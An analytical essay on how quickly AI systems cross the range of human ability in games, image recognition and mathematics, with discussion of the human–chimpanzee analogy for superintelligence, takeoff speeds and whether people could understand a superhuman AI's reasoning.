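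Grace had to rely on informed guesses about early Go programs in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The draughts program Chinook became world champion after six draws, when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).

StarCraft is a fast war game in which players command armies in real time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures the time from the original game to AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that beat a strong professional at the sequel. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more precisely than any human can. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa thought they were mostly right.

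The human standard for ImageNet was based on especially little data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) explains that the "beginners" were five people who tried the test without training, with a median score of 81%. The experts were two annotators who had studied the categories, and the better one made errors on 5.1% of the pictures. Nobody labels ImageNet pictures competitively, so the best possible human score could be much higher.

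Even allowing for large errors, machines took decades to cross the human range in chess. Their rate of improvement also didn't change much as they passed the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the winner of the Swedish engine rating list in 1984 had 1631 points. Combined with the AI Impacts figures, this gives an average gain of about 31 points a year up to 1984, 58 a year from then until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best engine was rated 3558. These numbers are rough because they come from different lists, but they don't show progress jumping across the human range or stopping at the top of it.

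### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but Grace's data on chess and Go contradicted it. He considered several ways to reconcile the two, beginning with Grace's own theory of harmful mutations, which explains why people differ. He thought it didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

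Perhaps, then, people are bad at chess because their brains are built for something else. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that has been locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. A child who needs a calculator builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations per second. A chess beginner might be using the brain in this roundabout way and playing almost as badly as anyone can, while a master may have found a way to use more of the brain's power.

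On this theory, human ability should vary widely in chess and mental arithmetic, and little in whatever brains evolved to do. ImageNet fits the theory, since people recognise objects all day long. Alexander's own counterexample was driving, which also uses eyesight and coordination, yet by 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that machines are never really at a human level, but are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, with an average somewhere in between. Alexander believed this but was surprised that the average fell inside the human range so often. A good answer came from a commenter called alexsloat, who said that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody races a computer at adding up a spreadsheet.

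Alexander's last suggestion is that the naive picture is right and the human range is immense. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved by ten points a year would take one year to get from mouse to chimp and fifteen to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

Alexander looked for support in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while chimp brains range from 275 to 500. He also tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimp to human is larger by subtraction (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimp is larger by division (a factor of 5 against 3). Alexander didn't know which method to use, and the data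 don't settle it. Any claim that one gap between minds is bigger than another depends on a choice like this.

If the range is immense, linear progress would take a long time to cross it. But it would also mean that evolution produced an enormous increase in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

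### The crossing in mathematics

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that olympiad gold was still a good baseline for what to expect from the leading models.

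By August an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open research problems with about $2,000 of computing, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI took about sixteen months to go from the level of the best school pupils to helping prove a hypothesis that had been open since 1859.

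By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four. An older estimate gives a sense of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, the share resolved in half a year is

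1 − 2^(−0.5/100) ≈ 0.0035

or about one problem in 300. The recent rate is some ninety times higher. The two studies chose their problems differently, so the multiple is only approximate, but no plausible correction would make it small.

The October results also suggest that there is room above the human range. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and reported results on 372, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and at least three were of the kind that might win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Because people had left all of these problems open, even a 9% rate is impressive, and human mathematicians had evidently not come close to the limit of what a mind can prove.

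### Why some crossings are slow and others fast

Part of the contrast depends on the starting point chosen. Chess programs could play at beginner level almost as soon as they existed, whereas image classifiers spent more than 14 years below the level of an untrained person and then took three years to surpass trained people. Measured from the first attempt, reaching top human level took 49 years in chess and in Go, 43 in draughts and at least 17 in image classification, which is a smaller difference than the table suggests. Programs were proving theorems in logic in the 1950s, so one could also say that mathematics took about seventy years.

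For many tasks, there is no recorded date for when AI entered the range of human ability. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure how long AI took to cross that range on more tasks, but its author largely gave up, partly because people often test programs only against experts.

The width of the human range doesn't fully explain how quickly machines cross it. A narrow range may explain their fast progress on ImageNet, because everybody with normal sight has practised recognising objects since infancy and even the least able people are good at it. In mathematics the range is much wider, since most people cannot follow the statement of a research problem, let alone solve it. Machines still went from olympiad level to the top of the human range in little more than a year.

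Having a clear test of success doesn't explain the difference in speed either. A computer can check a formal proof, but it can also check who has won a game of chess, and progress in chess was slow.

The method probably matters more. cnq7, a commenter on Alexander's post, pointed out that early chess programs worked by trying every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing, or about five doublings. Exponential growth in computer power therefore produced only steady growth in depth. Strong human players look at far fewer sequences because they can tell which ones are hopeless, and Go programs improved sharply when AlphaGo learned to do the same.

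*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster computers account for only 30–50% of the gain in chess engines' ratings, and better algorithms account for the rest.

Language models also start with most of what people have written down, whereas the early chess programs had only the few rules of thumb that their programmers wrote for them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model trained on descriptions of such tricks doesn't have to rediscover them, and can try them on problems their inventors never considered.

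Calendar years are also a poor measure of distance because spending changes so much. WebWire's *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* notes that a company can now assign thousands of AI agents to one mathematical problem. Spending on that scale can't be the main reason for the October results, since Leech and colleagues put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. That leaves out the cost of training the models, which few chess programmers ever had the budget to match.

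AI crossed the human range quickly where a large system could learn from a large body of human work, such as labelled pictures or mathematical papers. Hard science questions also fit this pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the best models did little better than random guessing on them in early 2023 and later outscored people with doctorates. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the leading models went from the level of an average person to that of a domain expert in under two and a half years. These cases are still few, and most involve language models, so they may have a single cause.

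Yudkowsky's prediction about speed looks much better now than it did when AI Impacts published its table, but his reason for it does not. He based it on the similarity of human brains, which is the same for chess as for mathematics and so can't explain why AI took fifty years to cross the human range in chess but only a few years in mathematics.

### Vinding's chess calculation

Chess ratings seem to offer a way to measure both the range of human ability and the room above it. Magnus Vinding uses them to argue against Yudkowsky's scale in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay mainly about the role of culture in human success. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any human has reached, is 2882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600.

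The human range is then 2882 − 300 = 2,582 points, and the gap between the best human and perfect play is 3600 − 2882 = 718 points. The human range therefore covers 78% of the distance from beginner to perfect play. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against a perfect player, while a beginner would need nearly three million games to score one point against Carlsen. Yudkowsky's scale would instead put the champion much closer to the beginner than to perfect play.

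The result is fairly robust to the rating we choose for a beginner, though the choice matters because Elo ratings are relative. If we start at 800, as AI Impacts does, instead of 300, people still cover 74% of the distance.

The estimate of perfect play, at the upper end, is weaker. People get their ratings from games against other people, while engines get theirs mostly from games against other engines, often on different hardware and at different speeds. A 3600 on an engine list and a 2882 on the human list therefore aren't comparable unless enough games connect the two groups. bbridgford's *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* already lists chess engines at "3600+". No engine can be better than perfect, so either the estimate of perfect play is too low or the lists don't match. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound.

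Draws cause a deeper problem. A team of computer scientists showed in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and most experts believe the same of chess. If so, a player who rarely makes a losing mistake can draw most games even against a perfect opponent. Suppose an engine plays 100 games against a perfect player, drawing 90 and losing ten. With half a point for each draw, the perfect player wins the match 55 to 45, which the formula turns into a rating gap of only 35 points. The gap would be just as small however much better the perfect player understood the game, because the rating depends only on results.

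Tests with a maximum score have the same limitation. The better ImageNet annotator was right on 94.9% of the pictures, so no machine could beat that score by more than 5.1 percentage points. Science has no obvious limit of this kind. No opponent can hold a mathematician to a draw, and, as djbinder says, a theorem stays proven, so later results can build on it. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game that doesn't represent all abilities. His calculation is good evidence that the human range can be wide, but poor evidence that there is little room above it in fields other than chess.

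### Definitions that use the human range as a ruler

Some forecasters define superintelligence by extending the human range upwards. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a superintelligence must outperform the best people at "virtually all" mental tasks, and its lead over them must be "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional. This presumably means twice as large, although "2x greater" could literally mean three times as large.

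The same forecasters define a "superintelligent AI researcher" this way, using the best and the median researcher at a leading AI project. They set a lower milestone for an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything. The two milestones distinguish matching the best people from being far ahead of them, a distinction people often don't make when they say "superhuman AI".

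Applying the definition requires choosing how to measure the gap. Suppose the median researcher produces one important result a year and the best produces ten. The difference is nine results, and twice that is 18, so a superintelligence would need to produce 10 + 18 = 28 a year. But if we measure the gap as a ratio, the best researcher is ten times as productive as the median, and doubling the gap means multiplying by ten twice more, so a superintelligence would need to produce 1,000.

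Performance in chess has a ceiling. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as the rating of a professional, which puts Carlsen, at 2882, 682 points ahead. A superintelligence would have to be another 1,364 points ahead, at 4246, but Vinding estimates that perfect play would rate 3600. If both figures are right, even a perfect player would not qualify. The words "virtually all" allow for a few such tasks, but nobody knows how many there are.

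Other definitions avoid multiplying gaps in ability. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?* describes levels by the AI researcher Meredith Ringel Morris, in which a "competent" system is as good as 50% of skilled adults. Percentages of people are easier to measure than gaps, but they can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires a system to do more than large groups of top experts could do together. That standard depends much more on how well people cooperate and what they have learned from each other than on the gap between the village idiot and Einstein.

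## The comparison with chimpanzees

The claim that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees combines several claims. As an argument in steps, it goes:

1. Humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
2. The biological difference behind this is modest. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago.
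3. A similar step above humans is possible.
4. So a system that took this step would dominate humans, and they would be unable to understand it.

The conclusion's claims about power and understanding are independent. A chess player can lose to an opponent whose every move makes sense afterwards, and people may fail to understand a system that has no power over them.

### Why humans dominate chimpanzees

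Vinding, whose essay is mainly an attack on this comparison, accepts that humans outperform chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks. But he says chimpanzees have better working memory and can apparently beat people at some video games, including ones with complicated mazes. He thinks the mental differences that matter most are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate well within their own groups.

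These differences led to symbolic language, which allowed people to build up sciences such as physics, and to technology that each generation inherits and improves. Chimpanzees lack both altogether. Vinding calls these developments "zero-to-one" steps and argues that they cannot happen twice. Once a species has gone from no physics to some physics, it can only improve its physics.

He also argues that the first humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but had nobody to teach them. Most of the gap in power therefore opened between early and modern humans, long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If so, much of what the first premise attributes to individual brains is the result of thousands of years of accumulated work.

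The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done much to develop this view. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson note that humans spread rapidly out of Africa about 60,000 years ago and now have a larger range than any other land vertebrate. Human tools are finely adapted to local conditions, and culture produces them much faster than genetic evolution can reshape a body.

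Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) illustrates the point with stranded European explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian outback, in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't know all the steps needed to make it safe to eat. Their brains were presumably as good as anyone's, but they lacked the local people's knowledge.

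If intelligence alone brought dominance, we would expect the smartest animal in an area to control the others. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, and its author knows of no such general pattern. Humans are the only clear example, and also the only species with cumulative culture.

That doesn't prove that a talent for culture started the process. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against inferring the cause of a change from the traits of present-day descendants. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but this doesn't mean that chihuahuas descend from unusually docile wolves. Human children may likewise be good at learning from adults because their ancestors already lived in groups where there was a lot to learn.

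### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the cultural account directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six concerned dealing with other minds.

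If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on social and non-social tasks. They should have led only on the social tasks if humans are instead especially good at learning from other people.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Telling which amount is larger | 71% | 66% | 64% |
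| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were three times as likely to use the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results support the cultural account, not the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

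The social gap depends heavily on one task. Each overall social score is the average of three scales, and one of these consists only of copying a demonstrated solution, with three trials per participant. Without that scale, the children average about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. That is still large, and copying is a skill humans should be good at according to the theory.

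Age is a bigger problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would presumably do very well on all 16 tasks. Herrmann and colleagues expect this too, and explain it by what children go on to learn from other people, but a general advantage that appears only after the age of three would produce the same result. They also found that the children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, and they accept that the special human ability may be to understand hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts.

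Later studies raise doubts about what the test measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens matched great apes on a version of it. A test on which monkeys and ravens do about as well as chimpanzees may not be sensitive to general intelligence. In that case, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent, though the children's lead in copying is too large to dismiss.

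### What the brain contributes

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because only some brains can make use of it. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with human carers, yet they copied a demonstrated solution only about one time in ten. No one could have taught a chimpanzee to write down the recipe for nardoo, though Burke and Wills would have learned to prepare it if somebody had shown them how.

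So the first premise holds in a weaker form. Humans dominate chimpanzees because human brains can take in what others know and add to it, and because humans have been doing so for a very long time. This is close to Bostrom's account, in which a modest advantage compounds over generations.

Vinding infers that improving a single machine would achieve much less than the comparison suggests, since a human brain also achieves little in isolation. This argument would be strong against a machine that had to start from nothing, but language models begin with much of what humanity has written and can use the same laboratories, banks and computer networks as everyone else. A machine that used this existing culture better than people do would therefore not need to build its own first.

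Humans have thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and chimpanzees have almost none. An AI that inherits human culture does not have this advantage over people, who can read the same books. To get far ahead, it has to learn much more from those books than people do, or discover things that are not in them.

### Whether AI should be expected to jump

People often use the second premise to predict a sudden jump in AI capability. They argue that if a threefold increase in brain size over a few million years turned an ape into a species that can land on the Moon, a modest improvement to an AI might bring an equally large gain.

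The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks it unlikely that our basic mental algorithms changed much after the split from chimpanzees, because the two brains are so similar and the time was so short. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he attributes human success to bigger brains, small adaptations for cultural learning and a much richer cultural environment. Describing human brains as "three times larger" may understate the difference, since a note beside the text gives a ratio of five or six for the frontal cortex.

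Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave an influential reply to the prediction in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Ngo's post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Evolution does not select for traits because they will be useful many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years.

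A dairy farmer breeds cows for milk and doesn't care how fast they run, so one lucky cross might make the herd much faster. Racehorse breeders have already used up the easy gains in speed. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the racehorse breeders. They try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

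*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, also attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans were the first species to pass on a large share of what they learned. AI developers already save what a model has learned, so they can't produce a similar jump just by starting to preserve it.

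Ngo objects that there are at least three possible reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture, and that Christiano's argument fits only one of them well. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select for cultural skills. Ngo gives this a 45% chance of being the main reason, but calls all of these estimates very rough. Cultural skills may instead be of little use to an animal until its other abilities reach a certain level (40%), or be too complex for it to acquire before then (15%). In either case, steady improvement in one set of abilities could suddenly make another set valuable or possible, and the same could happen in AI.

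Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement quickly. The field of AI neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If people had never seen cultural learning, Ngo suspects, they would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. Developers can also train systems only towards goals they can specify and measure, so they may miss valuable abilities for much the same reasons evolution did. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replied that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether developers would overlook similar ones.

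The recent record in mathematics mostly fits Christiano's view. Developers trained their models heavily on mathematics, and the models improved in recognisable stages. But they went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months, so smooth progress may still leave people little time to react. Ngo says that Christiano's continuous scenario is much faster than any mainstream view.

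Christiano's argument is about how suddenly a gap would open, and it doesn't limit how wide the gap could become. A machine that improved smoothly for twenty years could end up as far ahead of people as one that improved suddenly.

### Whether the step can be repeated

Vinding disputes the third premise, claiming that the decisive steps cannot happen twice. Astronomers can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve the predictions only slightly. Nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. People already harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, and harvesting more would be a difference of degree.

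The planets are a favourable example for him because their motion is one of the things science predicts best. We are much worse at predicting economies or explaining how a brain works. What counts as "zero-to-one" also depends on how broadly we define a field. Technology as a whole began only once, but nobody could edit a gene or release nuclear energy in 1900, and later generations went from zero to one in both. Such steps therefore repeat, and they support the cultural account because people took them without any change in their brains.

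The argument from chimpanzees needs something more specific, which is an ability that would transform what a mind can do and that no human has. Copying a skill exactly is a good candidate. Human teaching loses information at every step, and Ngo cites experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland which suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying gets more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

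average length of the chain = 1 / (1 − p)

If each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the chain of transmission lasts 10 attempts on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99.9% it lasts 1,000. A computer can copy a trained model without errors, so repeated copying need not degrade the model's skills. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) also expects advantages from copies cooperating and learning from one another.

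This is arguably a zero-to-one step, since no person has ever been able to transfer a complete skill to someone else. It might matter less than language did, and we have no way to compare the two in advance. But it shows that such steps did not end with human culture. It is also easy to understand, so a machine's ability need not be mysterious just because no human has it.

### Whether people could understand a superintelligence

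Chimpanzees don't understand elections or particle physics, and the comparison suggests that we would understand a superintelligence just as poorly. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, responded to a similar claim, that future machines would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind, such as psychology and computer science, that apply to minds very different from ours.

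The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, considers an extreme case in which our descendants turn the whole solar system into a "Matrioshka Brain", a vast computer powered by its star. Naam can still use physics to calculate how much computing it could do, and the speed of light limits how quickly two such brains around different stars could communicate. Because each brain's resources would be finite, he expects its parts to compete, and he would use game theory and evolutionary theory to describe how.

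Hanson and Naam are right that our position would be very different from that of a goldfish or a chimpanzee, but the understanding they describe is general. Someone who knows how many calories a person needs knows something true about politicians, but it won't help them much in following an election. Similarly, we may know that a superintelligence obeys the laws of physics and competes for resources, and still have no idea what it is about to do.

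The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. Just as any ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time, a mind that can create explanations can in principle grasp every explanation. On this view, a superintelligence could be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and we can make up for both with notes and computers.

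In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that each kind of mind can form only certain kinds of concepts. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat cannot, and we can grasp some things that a monkey cannot. Humans are also a product of evolution, so he sees no reason to think that we can grasp everything. His main candidate for something beyond our grasp is how the brain produces consciousness.

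Deutsch can reply that monkeys can't even ask the questions that are closed to them, whereas we can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This makes our position look different from the monkey's, at least for the questions we know about. But we wouldn't notice any questions that we couldn't ask. We also can't tell a problem that is closed to us from one that is merely very hard, since we would fail at both for a long time. So looking at human minds alone may never settle the disagreement.

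Even if Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand anything a machine does, they may not understand it in time to act. A chess player could eventually work out why an engine made a certain move, but the game may be over by then. If a machine's plan takes a week to carry out and ten years to explain, the people it affects are not much better off than if they could never have understood it.

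### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

We can test how closely we resemble the chimpanzees in this comparison by seeing whether a machine that knows more than we do can teach us. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

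AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the plans it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI could learn it from examples and then play better in related positions.

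Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and the future champion Dommaraju Gukesh, then took part in three stages. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages and puzzle counts imply the following scores:

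| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn, then withdrew it to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it directly. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it clever after seeing the calculations. On puzzles about this concept, the same player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

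Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is more than luck would usually produce, but the experiment had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle or from easier puzzles in the last stage. Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that one player didn't learn, in which AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces than to the safety of its king. Players sometimes wrote AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one.

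The selection of concepts matters even more than the size of the sample. The researchers discarded any concept the other AI couldn't learn, and their method could find only concepts that AlphaZero represents in a fairly simple way. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, as Deutsch would expect. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

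The lessons also did not close the gap in playing strength. AlphaZero can calculate far more lines of play than any grandmaster, and Schut and colleagues accept that nobody can transfer that capacity to a person. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world and had AlphaZero's calculations in front of them. An average club player would probably have learned much less, so "humans can understand it" may be true only of a handful of experts.

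### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no version for people to read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

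Mathematicians could be sure that the proof was correct long before they could follow it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement experts had earlier written in Lean. Several separately written programs had also checked the proof itself. Chimpanzees can't check a human claim that they don't understand, whereas people can build a simple, reliable checker and run a machine's argument through it.

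The proof also quickly became much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone reading one line per second without a break would need about 197 days for the original and 21 hours for the new version. A second edition, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. So the length of the first proof was a poor guide to how hard the mathematics is, and a machine's first version of a result may be far more complicated than necessary.

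Someone can read the lines without understanding the argument. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. In the draft of 22 November, he deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements that he doesn't prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

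People catch up with some proofs much faster than others. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new proofs, all of which relied heavily on AI, by how well people had "digested" them. The first, about the Euler equations of fluid flow, already had a version that people could read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested. In September, Tao (2026) had learned the key ideas of an earlier result on fluids from Tristan Buckmaster, who co-wrote it and explained them over the phone. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable form.

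So far, nothing suggests that the Riemann proof is closed to humans in McGinn's sense. Tao's first impression is that it uses modern developments in known fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is apparently built from human ideas, and Alpöge guided the work for months. A proof built from concepts that no human had ever formed would be a better test of McGinn's claim.

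But the difference in speed is already large. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that people using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours. By contrast, people may need years to absorb a long argument by an AI.

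People will also depend on AI to explain what AI has done, as Sernau and Rubinstein did, and such explanations can be misleading. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the Lean version that the computer checked. A reader could therefore understand the whole written proof and still not know why the Lean version works.

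Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make a result feel natural, because the purpose of proofs was always to further human understanding. Mathematicians can wait for such explanations. If Lean has verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it has ruled out the main risk, that the proof is wrong, and the result will stay true while they work on explaining it. If an AI proposed a new economic policy or military strategy, people would often have to decide whether to adopt it before they understood it, and they would have no equivalent of Lean to check it with.

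## Limits of the human brain that machines need not share

We can learn what a smaller brain lacks by studying chimpanzees, but there is no living animal with a better mind than ours to study. Another way to look for room above the human level is to ask what limits the human brain and whether those limits would also apply to a computer.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits on time, computation and communication shape human intelligence. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to think with, and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Other animals share these limits, but machines need not. Griffiths mainly uses the limits to explain why people learn quickly, break problems into parts and pass on knowledge, rather than to judge which kind of mind is better.

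### Time, computation and communication

Humans had to learn from few examples, since anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived to see them all. Even a lifetime of learning provides much less than a million hours of experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Griffiths calculates that speaking that many words at 150 a minute would take over 5,000 years. A million hours of speech at that pace contains 9 billion words, so GPT-3's training text was roughly 40 times longer than what a person could hear in a lifetime.

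A learner with little data needs good inductive biases, which are the factors other than the data that lead it to one conclusion over another. Developers of machines can often get more data instead, which Griffiths says is usually easier and works better. The resulting system can know far more than any person while having learned less from each example.

People also can't add computing capacity to their brains when a problem is hard, so they set themselves subgoals. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube work through stages, such as completing one side, and need around 50 moves. The shortest solution never takes more than 20 moves, but such solutions follow no pattern that a person could easily learn, while the human methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths uses the same idea to explain why Go experts find some machine moves alien. A move may slightly improve the chance of winning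 many steps later without serving any purpose that a player could name.

With enough computing power, a machine could plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals, but hard problems rarely allow this. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), other agents had first solved an easier version without viscosity, and the company gave their solution to the 10,000 agents as a starting point.

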